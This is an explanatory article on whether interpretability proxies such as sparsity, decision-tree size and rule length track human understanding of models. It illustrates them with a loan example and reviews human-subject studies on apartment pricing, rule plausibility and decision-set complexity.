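# Choosing proxies for interpretability: do sparsity and decision-tree form track human understanding?

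## What a proxy for interpretability is and why researchers use one

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its predictions. A model is a rule, fitted to past data, that takes a description of a case, such as a loan applicant or a patient, and returns a prediction. Many models combine so many quantities that nobody can follow the calculation, and researchers working on lending, medicine and criminal justice have looked for models that people can follow. A computer can score a model's accuracy on held-out data in seconds, but finding out whether people understand the model takes participants, tasks and time, and nobody can do it for every candidate that a training algorithm tries. So researchers usually optimise something they can count, most often the number of features a model uses or the size of a decision tree. Each of these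 is a *proxy*, meaning a quantity or model class that researchers can check without people and use in place of measured human understanding.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as a system's ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". A count of features doesn't directly measure human understanding, so anyone who treats it as equivalent to interpretability needs some evidence that the two are correlated.

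Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people want interpretability when nobody can write down everything a system ought to do. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance. Someone who can read the model's reasoning can still look for faults that nobody specified. Using a proxy therefore seems slightly awkward, because it replaces interpretability with a second formal objective, which may also be incomplete. Their example of an incomplete objective is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. A count of features can likewise fail to capture whether people understand a model.

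### A loan decision in three forms

Suppose a lender records eight features of each applicant: income, missed payments in the past year, savings, existing debt, years in the current job, number of open accounts, age of the oldest account and size of the loan. A *decision tree* sends each applicant through a series of tests. The lender's tree has two:

1. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If not, approve. If so, go to the second test.
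2. Does the applicant earn more than £40,000? If so, approve. If not, refuse.

For an applicant who missed one payment and earns £35,000, the answer to the first test is yes and the answer to the second is no, so the tree predicts "refuse". The endpoints that hold the predictions are called *leaves*, and this tree has three. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) defines *depth* as the length of the longest path from the first test (the root) to a leaf. This tree has a depth of two, although an applicant with no missed payments reaches a leaf after one test. The same paper defines a tree's *size* as its number of leaves. Other authors count all the nodes, both tests and leaves, which gives five for this tree. With yes/no tests, the two counts always rise together because a tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests.

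The lender could instead use a linear score. The score is the applicant's income in tens of thousands of pounds, minus two for every missed payment, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 2. The same applicant scores 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 and is refused. Formally, the model has a weight for each of the eight features, but six of the weights are zero. *Sparsity* means having few non-zero or active parts. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) describe how a practitioner imposes sparsity on a linear model by limiting the number of non-zero parameters. They say the model can be easier to understand because it has fewer parameters to analyse, but that practitioners should do this only if they believe that just a few signals drive the outcome.

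The usual name for this count is *L0*. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, write it, for a vector of parameters θ, as

$$\|\theta\|_0 = \sum_j \mathbb{I}[\theta_j \neq 0],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a non-zero parameter and 0 otherwise. The loan score has weights (1, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so its L0 is 2. Changing the −2 to −200 would leave the count where it is. The tree also uses two features of the eight, yet it has three leaves, and so a claim that a model is "sparse" says little until one knows which parts the author counted.

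A third way to write the lender's policy is as a *decision set*, a collection of independent if-then rules. Each leaf of the tree becomes a rule:

- If there is no missed payment, approve.
- If there is a missed payment and income is above £40,000, approve.
- If there is a missed payment and income is £40,000 or less, refuse.

The order of the rules makes no difference. Under the formal definition in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), a case that satisfies exactly one rule takes that rule's label, a case that satisfies none takes a default label, and a tie-breaking function settles any case that satisfies several. Because the lender's rules come from the leaves of a tree, exactly one applies to every applicant. If the lender shortened the second rule to "if income is above £40,000, approve", an applicant with a clean record and a £50,000 income would satisfy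 two rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues score a decision set higher for short rules and for rules that do not overlap, and even in this small example, improving one measure makes the other worse.

All three versions are small enough to work through by hand. This is roughly the idea of *simulatability*, which is how well a person can work out a model's output for a given input. The term comes from the discussion of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton notes that a model could be judged by its total size or by the work a single prediction takes. The difference matters for trees, because their total size can grow much faster than the work per prediction. A full tree of depth ten has 1,024 leaves, but a single prediction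 takes only ten tests. Whether that tree is simulatable depends on whether the person needs one prediction or an understanding of the whole tree.

### Restricting the class and penalising complexity

Researchers build proxies into training in two ways. They can restrict the model class, for instance by searching only among trees. Or they can add a *regulariser*, a penalty in the training objective that favours models with a chosen property, such as fewer non-zero weights. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put both into a single expression:

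$$\min_{f \in A} \ \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f, z_i) + C\,P(f) \right].$$

Here L measures the error of model f on a past case z, so the first term is the average error over n past cases. In the second term, P is a penalty for complexity and the constant C sets its weight. A is the set of models that meet the constraint, and only models in A are allowed. Rudin and colleagues treat the decision to use a tree at all as a constraint of this kind.

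For trees, the penalty is often the number of leaves. If the lender has 1,000 past applicants, uses the fraction of wrong predictions as the loss and sets C at 0.01, then each extra leaf adds as much to the total as ten wrong predictions, so a fourth leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than ten. This calculation includes no evidence that people find four leaves harder to understand than three. Rudin and colleagues suggest choosing C either from the trade-off the user wants or by cross-validation, which picks the value that predicts best on data held back from training and doesn't involve anyone who will read the model.

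A strict limit can also take the form of a penalty. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction of a complicated model by fitting a simple model to its behaviour near that case. Their objective includes a complexity term Ω, which may be the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. For text they allow at most K words in the explanation and write this as

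$$\Omega(g) = \infty \cdot \mathbb{1}[\|w_g\|_0 > K],$$

a penalty of zero up to K non-zero weights and an infinite one beyond. They remark that K could be as large as the user can handle. In their own work they held it constant and left other values for later study.

Restricting the model class is rarely enough in practice, because the class of decision trees includes trees with a thousand leaves. Lipton argues that no model class is intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules. Researchers therefore tend to limit a model's size as well as its class. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its ordinary decision trees to ensure simulatability. It also includes GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the tree with the best balance between accuracy and a small number of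 leaves.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability by who takes part and what they do. In *application-grounded evaluation*, the intended users do the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it and the experimenter records how well they do. This directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, so Doshi-Velez and Kim count success as strong evidence. They add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others with the same task.

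*Human-grounded evaluation* also tests people, but on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, so that researchers can use lay participants instead of scarce experts. In one such task, forward simulation, the participant receives an explanation and an input and works out the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the loan tree, an experimenter would give the participant the two tests and the applicant's details and ask what the tree would decide.

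*Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses no human participants. The researcher chooses a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy and scores models against it, for example by showing that a new method produces sparser models than competing methods do.

Doshi-Velez and Kim defend this third level mainly on the grounds that even a study with lay participants takes time, money and often ethics board approval, which may be more than a machine learning researcher can manage. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, also quotes the argument that small parameter changes can generate thousands of different explanations, far faster than anyone could run studies on them.

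Doshi-Velez and Kim write that functionally-grounded evaluation is most appropriate once people have already validated the model class or regulariser, for instance in human-grounded experiments. Researchers who report sparser models than their competitors' therefore assume that somebody has shown sparsity to be a suitable measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow functionally-grounded evaluation when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They give decision trees as an example of a plausible proxy, because researchers have considered them interpretable in many situations.

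Using a proxy avoids the difficulty of experiments on people, but it leaves a hard optimisation problem, which Doshi-Velez and Kim describe as usually discrete, non-convex and often non-differentiable. In the loan score, the L0 count is discrete because a model can use two features or three, but not two and a half. It is non-differentiable because it jumps when a weight leaves zero. Everywhere else it is flat, so its slope doesn't show a training algorithm which weights to remove. It is non-convex because the average of two models can have a higher L0 than the average of their L0s. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only missed payments each have an L0 of 1, but averaging their weights gives a model with an L0 of 2.

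No survey here directly measures how often researchers meet the condition about prior validation, but Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, counted how many papers report any human study. They found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. Suh and colleagues read those 253 and found that 128 reported some form of human study, which is 0.7% of the total. This is a lower bound, because the search would miss a paper that described a user study without using any of the search phrases in its title or abstract. They also cite *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, which covered 300 conference papers, one in five of which had tested users. Still, they point out that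 even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%. Some papers without a human study gave as their reason that the method was explainable by design. They were using the model class as a proxy without validating it.

A paper does not need to run its own study if an earlier one has validated the same proxy, so the practice can be sound even if few papers test their proxies. But this requires a body of earlier validation studies whose participants and tasks match those the new paper is concerned with.

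Rudin and colleagues doubt that a single best definition of interpretability exists, and they advise including whatever measure helps with the problem. They produce many models that satisfy the known constraints, let domain experts choose among them, and use the experts' reasons to refine the measure. This involves people earlier than a user study at the end would. But the experts' choices are weaker evidence of understanding than a test, since an expert can prefer a model without being able to work out what it would predict.

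Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the links between the three levels were largely unknown, and they put the gaps as three open questions:

1. Which proxies are best for which real-world applications?
2. What should researchers consider when they design simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one?
3. What should they consider when they characterise proxies for the quality of an explanation?

The first question connects functionally-grounded to application-grounded evaluation, the second human-grounded to application-grounded, and the third human-grounded to functionally-grounded. To answer these questions, they imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under thirty. With enough cells filled, researchers could use a statistical method to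 look for the hidden factors that make certain methods suit certain tasks, and then to suggest a method for an untried task. Every cell would need a study in a real application, which they concede would be expensive. They propose to start with guesses about the factors, such as how much time the user has, and to test those guesses on lay people with simulated tasks.

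## Deciding what people must be able to do with the model

Before filling in a cell of the table that Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined, researchers would have to decide what the people in the study should be able to do with the model. In the loan tree example, a rejected applicant mostly wants to know what would have changed the decision. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the tree when a case looks odd, and a regulator wants to find out whether the lender treats some group unfairly. A short tree might help one of these people and not the others, so a claim that a proxy tracks understanding means little unless the ability is specified.

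There are at least six candidates:

- *Simulating an output*: working out that the tree refuses an applicant with one missed payment and an income of £35,000.
- *Verifying a prediction*: checking, given those details and the answer "refuse", that the tree really gives that answer.
- *Answering a what-if question*: working out that the tree would approve the same applicant on £41,000.
- *Noticing an error*: realising that the tree is wrong about this applicant, perhaps because the missed payment was the bank's own mistake.
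- *Following good advice*: going along with the tree when it is more accurate than one's own judgement.
- *Accepting the model as plausible*: finding its rules satisfactory as an explanation.

In their experiments on decision sets, Lage and colleagues (2019) used simulation, verification and what-if questions. The right answers to these questions depend only on the model. To tell whether someone has noticed an error or followed good advice, an experimenter also needs to know how the case turned out. *Plausibility*, how readily a person accepts a model or rule as an explanation, has no right answer, so an experimenter can only measure it by asking people.

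Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, treat interpretability as a property nobody can set or measure directly. Researchers can change factors that may influence it, such as the number of features, and measure outcomes it may affect, such as how well people guess the model's output. The same factor may help with one outcome and harm another. The team tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, pre-registering their hypotheses for each one before collecting the data.

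### Apartment prices with two features or eight

Participants in all four experiments estimated the selling prices of apartments with the help of a linear model. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For the first experiment they took apartments sold on the Upper West Side of New York and described each by eight features, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. The simpler model used two of these:

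$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000.$$

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the smaller model predicts a price of $1,015,000. The larger model kept the same two coefficients and intercept and added coefficients for the other six features, so the two models had an L0 of 2 and 8. Each explained 82% of the variance in prices. The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception described below, chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the model looked rather than what it predicted.

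The researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone could see all eight features of every apartment, and everyone with a model had to say correctly how many features it used before they could start. After ten practice apartments with the true prices, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The averages for the first ten new apartments were as follows.

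| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's prediction | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
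| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Sparsity worked well as a proxy for simulatability. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed its output much better than the other groups did (p < 0.001). With two features, showing the coefficients cut the average error by $74,000. With eight, people who saw the coefficients did $22,000 worse than those who did not, apparently because eight weights were more than they could use. Even when the coefficients were hidden, people guessed the two-feature model better than the eight-feature one, by $33,000. Feature count therefore carries some information about simulatability whether or not the weights are visible, but most of the benefit appeared when the model was both small and visible.

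The researchers expected people to follow the predictions of the small visible model more closely than those of the large hidden one, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5). Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed any of the models more closely. On these ten apartments, the two-feature model was wrong by about $180,000 on average, while the people using it were wrong by more than $230,000. Participants who had a model were still far more accurate than those who had none, and about equally accurate whichever form of the model they saw.

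The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people. The results barely changed. The average error in guessing the model's prediction was $12,000 for the small visible model and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the other models. People again followed the small visible model no more closely than the large hidden one.

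Distance from the model's prediction is a crude measure of following advice, because a person may have had a similar price in mind all along. In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, the researchers therefore collected an estimate $u_1$ before participants saw the model and a second estimate $u_2$ after they saw its prediction m. They then calculated the *weight of advice*,

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}.$$

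Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one (p = 0.2).

However, that comparison changes two things at once, and their effects can offset each other. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separate them in their appendix. The number of features had no detectable effect on how far people followed the model in any of the three experiments. The effect of visible coefficients varied between experiments. In the first, people who saw the coefficients ended up slightly further from the model's predictions (about $160,000 against $148,000, p = 0.016). In the third, visible coefficients affected the weight of advice (p = 0.001), and the pairwise comparison implies that people gave more weight to a model whose coefficients they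 could see. This evidence is not enough to choose between showing and hiding coefficients if the aim is to get people to follow good advice.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

The last two of the twelve apartments tested whether people would catch a mistake. The models add $350,000 for each bathroom, no matter how small the apartment is. Apartment 11 had one bedroom, two bathrooms and a true price of $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. The eight-feature model priced it about $90,000 lower, making this the one apartment where the two models' predictions did not match. The researchers made up Apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million.

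People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price of apartment 12 than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), and the second experiment gave the same result (p < 0.001). The researchers had expected that seeing the coefficients would make people better at spotting such errors. On apartment 11, participants who saw the coefficients gave estimates further from the true price. People with no model came closest, so having any model at all made estimates worse there.

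In the third experiment, the effect of visible coefficients disappeared for these two apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, participants had priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model, so they had probably noticed the odd number of bathrooms, whereas participants in the earlier experiments went straight to a screen full of numbers. Second, participants in the earlier experiments had just guessed the model's prediction, and that guess may have anchored their own estimate. If so, good simulation can make an error harder to correct, because someone who simulates a model well will guess too high when the model's prediction is too high.

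The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the first of these explanations. The researchers dropped the guessing step to remove the anchor. Everyone used the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. For the unusual apartments, half the participants also saw a warning that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients valued the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for those who did not. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the averages without the warning were $1.03 million for people who saw the coefficients and $0.92 million for those who did not. With the warning, they were $0.89 million and $0.84 million, which do not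 differ significantly.

These results are consistent with the idea that a display full of coefficients distracts people from the case itself, but they do not establish it. The warning also indicated what to correct, so some participants may have lowered their estimates simply to follow the instruction. The researchers did not record what participants looked at or how they reasoned.

The visible coefficients caused the harm, not the number of features. Everyone in the fourth experiment had the two-feature model, so model size cannot explain the difference there, and in the first experiment the number of features had no detectable effect on the results for apartment 12 (p = 0.29). But the evidence that the number of features is harmless is mixed. It had a small effect on the results for apartment 12 in the second experiment (p = 0.045) and a clearer one in the third (p = 0.001), where visible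 coefficients had no effect.

This is a problem for anyone who uses sparsity as a general measure of interpretability, because a model's L0 is the same whether or not people can see its weights. People simulated the sparse model best when they could see its weights, but in three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing a large error. Researchers who measured only simulation would have recommended the sparse model with visible weights without reservation.

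These results come from lay people pricing apartments with linear models, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that experts, other tasks or decision trees might give different results. Two details of the models may also have affected the results. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it did not use, and may have distrusted it as a result. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which made statistical sense given the other features but may have looked like a mistake.

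### Plausibility and the length of rules

Participants in the first experiment also rated their confidence in each of the model's predictions. Those with the small visible model were more confident than those with the large hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed their model's predictions no more closely. In the second experiment the difference in confidence was no longer significant. What people say about a model is evidently different from how they use it, and a separate line of research has concentrated on what they say.

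*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, which is close to simulatability. It defines a model as more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it. A model can be comprehensible without being plausible. For example, a model that predicts the most common outcome for everybody is very easy to apply, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation. The paper places a third property, justifiability, between the two. A model is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. The paper's example of a model that violates such constraints is one in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones.

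They suspected that the usual preference for short rules might be wrong when the goal is plausibility, and tested this by showing people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases. Their paper gives two rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms as an example. The short rule has a single condition, a foul odour, and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The long rule has five conditions (a white veil, close gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring) and covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Participants said which rule in each pair they found more plausible, and how strongly.

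The experiment on rule length accounts for only 1,002 of the 2,958 judgments that the project collected from 390 people over five experiments. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and is positive here if people preferred longer rules. People did not prefer shorter rules in any domain. The correlation was practically zero for rules about traffic accidents (0.05) and films (−0.01), and it was positive and statistically significant for rules about the quality of life in cities (0.20) and mushrooms (0.37).

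The mushroom result is less certain than its size suggests. It comes from ten pairs of rules, and the analysis treats the 250 judgments as independent, though only 84 people made them. A few unusual rules or participants could account for much of the correlation.

People may also have liked the longer rules because an added condition can make a description sound more convincing while making it less probable. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1983), people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and 85% judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some people may also misread "and" as combining two groups, as it does when someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party and means everyone in either group.

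To check whether people had misread the rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the city and mushroom comparisons with new participants, who first had to pass test questions on the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03), but for mushrooms it fell only to 0.28 and was still significant. The harder test excluded many more people (44% of applicants for the mushroom task, up from 13%), so the new participants may have differed from the earlier ones in more than how well they understood "and". Still, at least part of the preference for long rules seems to come from misunderstanding them.

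Another of their experiments shows that people's acceptance of a rule can depend only loosely on the evidence for it. They told participants how many films each rule covered and what share it classified correctly. In one pair, the shorter rule covered 995 films and classified 52% of them correctly, while the longer one covered 55 and classified 53% correctly. A one-point advantage on so few films is almost worthless as evidence. Across such pairs, people preferred rules with a higher share of correct predictions (τ = 0.24), but the number of films a rule covered had no detectable effect.

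### What experts accept

Lay people who judge rules about mushrooms know little about the subject, and experts may have better reasons for accepting a rule. Most of the evidence on experts comes from medicine. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an early study by Kononenko (1993) in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed the weight of every attribute for and against the conclusion. In later work by Gamberger and Lavrač (2003), medical experts also found rules more plausible once the researchers had added supporting factors, which are further attributes that differ between the groups but that the rule does not need.

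Pazzani and colleagues (2001) found, as Fürnkranz and colleagues report, that experts accept rules more readily if the rules respect monotonicity constraints, which require each condition to count in the direction that prior knowledge suggests. The second rule in the lender's decision set breaks such a constraint. It approves an applicant who has a missed payment and an income above £40,000, so a missed payment appears among the reasons for approval. The rule is correct, and anyone can apply it, but a credit expert might well object to it. Pazzani and colleagues changed their learning algorithm to ignore attribute values that usually go with a different outcome from the one the rule predicts. For the lender, this would remove the missed payment and leave "if income is above £40,000, approve". Here the more acceptable rule is also the shorter one, whereas Kononenko's experts wanted more conditions.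 Counting conditions cannot capture both preferences, because experts care about which conditions a rule contains.

Pazzani complained in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Since then, studies that gave people problems to solve have tended to favour smaller models, as the apartment experiments did for simulation. Studies that asked for opinions have given mixed results. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models, and Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the students called the larger ones more comprehensible when they knew the subject and the smaller ones when they did not. The students judged comprehensibility themselves, and nobody checked whether they could use the models.

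Work on plausibility measures whether people accept a model, which is different from whether they understand it. If people prefer a longer rule because they misread "and", their preference is evidence that they misunderstand the rule. Preferences for long or short rules therefore neither refute nor confirm the claim that short rules are easier to simulate. Acceptance still matters because a doctor who rejects a model will not use it, however easily she could work out its predictions. Her objection may also be correct, since experts often know things that are missing from the data. But an expert's rejection looks the same whether the model has made a mistake or found something new. Researchers should therefore measure acceptance separately, in addition to testing what people can do with the model.

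### Matching the ability to the use

An auditor looks for faults across the whole model, often before anyone relies on it. Visible coefficients can help a great deal. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments after seeing from the coefficients that the models would overvalue extra bathrooms. So the same display that led participants to miss an error in a single case allowed specialists to predict where errors would occur. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper on assessing AI models, similarly argues that interpretability should help evaluators repair known failures, detect faulty reasoning behind correct outputs, and anticipate new failures. For this purpose it requires claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and an auditor's sense that a model looks reasonable meets none of these conditions.

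A doctor at the bedside, with one patient and little time, needs to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Being able to recite its calculation matters only if it helps her do that. A scientist who hopes to learn from a model wants to find a relationship in it that can be used elsewhere. A pilot for the third apartment experiment offers a little evidence on this. People who had worked with the small visible model made first guesses about new apartments that were closer to its predictions, even though they had not yet seen those predictions. They had apparently picked up the prices per bathroom and per square foot. Whether that counts as learning depends on whether the model's prices are right, since people would have picked up wrong ones just as easily.

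The matches in the table below are judgements, because none of these experiments tested auditors, doctors or scientists at their own work.

| Use | Abilities to test | Evidence on small or visible models |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Answering what-if questions; predicting where the model will fail | Visible coefficients let Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find cases that the models would overprice |
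| Bedside decision | Following good advice; noticing an error in a single case | For lay people pricing apartments, fewer features had no detectable effect on following advice, and visible coefficients made errors harder to notice in three of four experiments |
| Scientific discovery | Applying the relationship to new cases; checking it against prior knowledge and fresh data | People simulated the small visible model best; plausibility is a poor guide, because people sometimes preferred longer rules for bad reasons |

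## Choosing what sparsity should count

Suppose a researcher has decided that loan officers must be able to simulate a model. Sparsity is a reasonable proxy for that, since people in the apartment experiments simulated the two-feature model best. But those experiments varied only the number of features, and a rule-based model has other parts that one could count. In the lender's decision set, they come out as follows:

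- *Features*: two, missed payments and income.
- *Rules*: three.
- *Terms per rule*: one in the first rule and two in each of the others, so five in all.
- *Repeated terms*: missed payments come up three times and income twice.
- *Named concepts*: none, because every term refers to something the lender recorded.
- *Parts used for one prediction*: one term for an applicant with a clean record, two for anyone else.

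Lowering one of these counts can raise another. The lender could define a "sound" applicant as one who has no missed payment or earns more than £40,000, then approve sound applicants and refuse the rest. Every applicant would get the same decision as before. This version has two rules instead of three and two terms instead of five, but it adds a named concept with its own definition. Whether it is sparser depends on what is counted, and only a test on people can show whether it is easier to use.

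### What the case for sparsity supports

The usual argument for sparsity comes from psychology. Miller (1956) argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and machine learning papers often cite this as a reason to keep models small. But an item in Miller's sense can be complex. For example, the string CIAFBINSA is easier to remember as three American agencies (CIA, FBI, NSA) than as nine letters. Interpretability researchers use the term *cognitive chunk* for a part of an explanation that a person handles as one item.

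Miller's limit applies to chunks, and a chunk may be one feature or a combination of ten. It also applies to what people hold in their heads, whereas someone using a printed decision set can look back at it. Miller's argument gives no reason to think a list of eight rules is much worse than a list of six.

Rudin and colleagues add practical reasons for sparsity that do not depend on memory limits. A sparse model is easier to troubleshoot, and it is easier to work out how changing one input would change the prediction. Practitioners in healthcare and criminal justice sometimes have to memorise a model, which rules out a large one. Sparse models also leave less room for typing errors. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. It could require more than 130 variables, and mistyped values have influenced outcomes. If a clerk gets one field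 in a hundred wrong, a form with 130 fields has a 73% chance of containing a mistake, compared with 5% for a form with five fields.

Each of these reasons supports a different count. Typing errors depend on how many raw fields a user fills in, while the effort of memorising depends on the size of the whole model. The difficulty of a what-if question about income depends on how many times income enters the calculation. A researcher who cites all of these reasons and then minimises the number of non-zero weights addresses some of them only indirectly.

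Rudin and colleagues argue that the right interpretability constraints depend on the domain, and that sparsity suits tabular data, where each feature means something by itself. An image classifier that used only a few pixels would be extremely sparse but no easier to understand. Even for tabular data, they warn that more sparsity does not always help, citing Elomaa's (1994) remark that people resist overly simple accounts of complex relations. For loan decisions, they suggest that one might prefer several small models, each covering a factor such as length of credit or history of default, with a larger model to combine the results. This design has more parts than one short formula, but a loan officer can work through it in stages.

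### What slows people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied which kinds of complexity make decision sets hard to use, so that researchers would know which ones to penalise. They ran six experiments on three kinds of complexity in two domains. For each experiment they recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 900 in all, and paid them $3 for a session that averaged 19 minutes.

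The rules described aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In the recipe domain, they linked an alien's circumstances, such as "weekend" or "laughing", to the groups of food it liked. In the clinical domain, they linked symptoms to classes of drugs. The two domains used the same logic and differed only in vocabulary and apparent stakes. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble ones that an algorithm might learn. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the technical report on the same study, gives a typical rule: "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". An on-screen dictionary listed the foods in each group.

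Each participant did three tasks: picking something the alien would accept (simulation), saying whether a suggested meal or drug fitted the rules (verification), and saying whether that answer would change if one observation about the alien changed (counterfactual).

The experiments on model size used decision sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output. The experiments on cognitive chunks used 1, 3 or 5 chunks, each a combination of inputs that recurred in the rules. Half of these decision sets named and defined every chunk on a separate line, and the other half wrote out the combination wherever it occurred. In the experiments on repeated terms, the alien's features appeared 2 to 5 times in the rules.

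The researchers kept only participants who answered every question correctly in one of two practice rounds, and dropped six more who took over five minutes on a single question, leaving 367 of the 900. The results therefore apply to people who could already handle this kind of logic. They may be a fair guide to how well trained staff would understand a decision set, but they are a less reliable guide for a rejected applicant who has never seen one.

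The table gives the effect on response time, which the researchers measured only for correct answers. They estimated the extra seconds per unit by regression across the three tasks. The last column is that estimate multiplied by the range.

| Change to the decision set | Range tested | Extra seconds per unit (clinical, recipe) | Extra seconds over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lines | 2 to 10 | 1.2, 1.0 | 9, 8 |
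| More terms in each output | 2 to 5 | 2.4, 1.6 | 7, 5 |
| More cognitive chunks | 1 to 5 | 6.0, 5.9 | 24, 24 |
| Naming the chunks | unnamed to named | 13.0, 7.9 | 13, 8 |
| More repeated terms | 2 to 5 | 1.9, 0.9 | 6, 3 |

New chunks slowed people most, adding roughly 20 seconds according to the researchers' summary, and greater length added about 10 seconds. Repeated terms added a few seconds at most, and that effect was not statistically significant in either domain. The order was similar for all three tasks, though the tasks differed in difficulty. Simulation was quickest, and counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer.

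The comparison between chunks and lines was not quite even. The researchers designed the questions so that participants had to work through every chunk to reach the answer, but participants could scan past lines that didn't apply. So some of the difficulty that a chunk adds comes from its being a required step.

The paper is also inconsistent about the effects of size. Its text says that the number of lines and the number of output terms had statistically significant effects on response time only in the recipe domain, but its table of significance tests shows these effects only in the clinical domain. In the technical report, the p-values for lines and output terms are 0.000014 and 0.00007 in the clinical domain, and 0.003 and 0.04 in the recipe domain. The researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, and with the 66 tests in the table, the threshold would be about 0.0008, which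 only the clinical results meet. The technical report repeats both the sentence and the table. The text and the tables also name opposite domains for three other results, which suggests that somebody swapped the domain labels in one or the other. Either way, longer decision sets slowed people in both domains, and the effect passed the corrected threshold in one of them.

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, which hardly changed. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed. Participants could reread the rules for as long as they liked, so complexity slowed them down instead. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower, so a doctor with only two minutes might make mistakes with complex rules.

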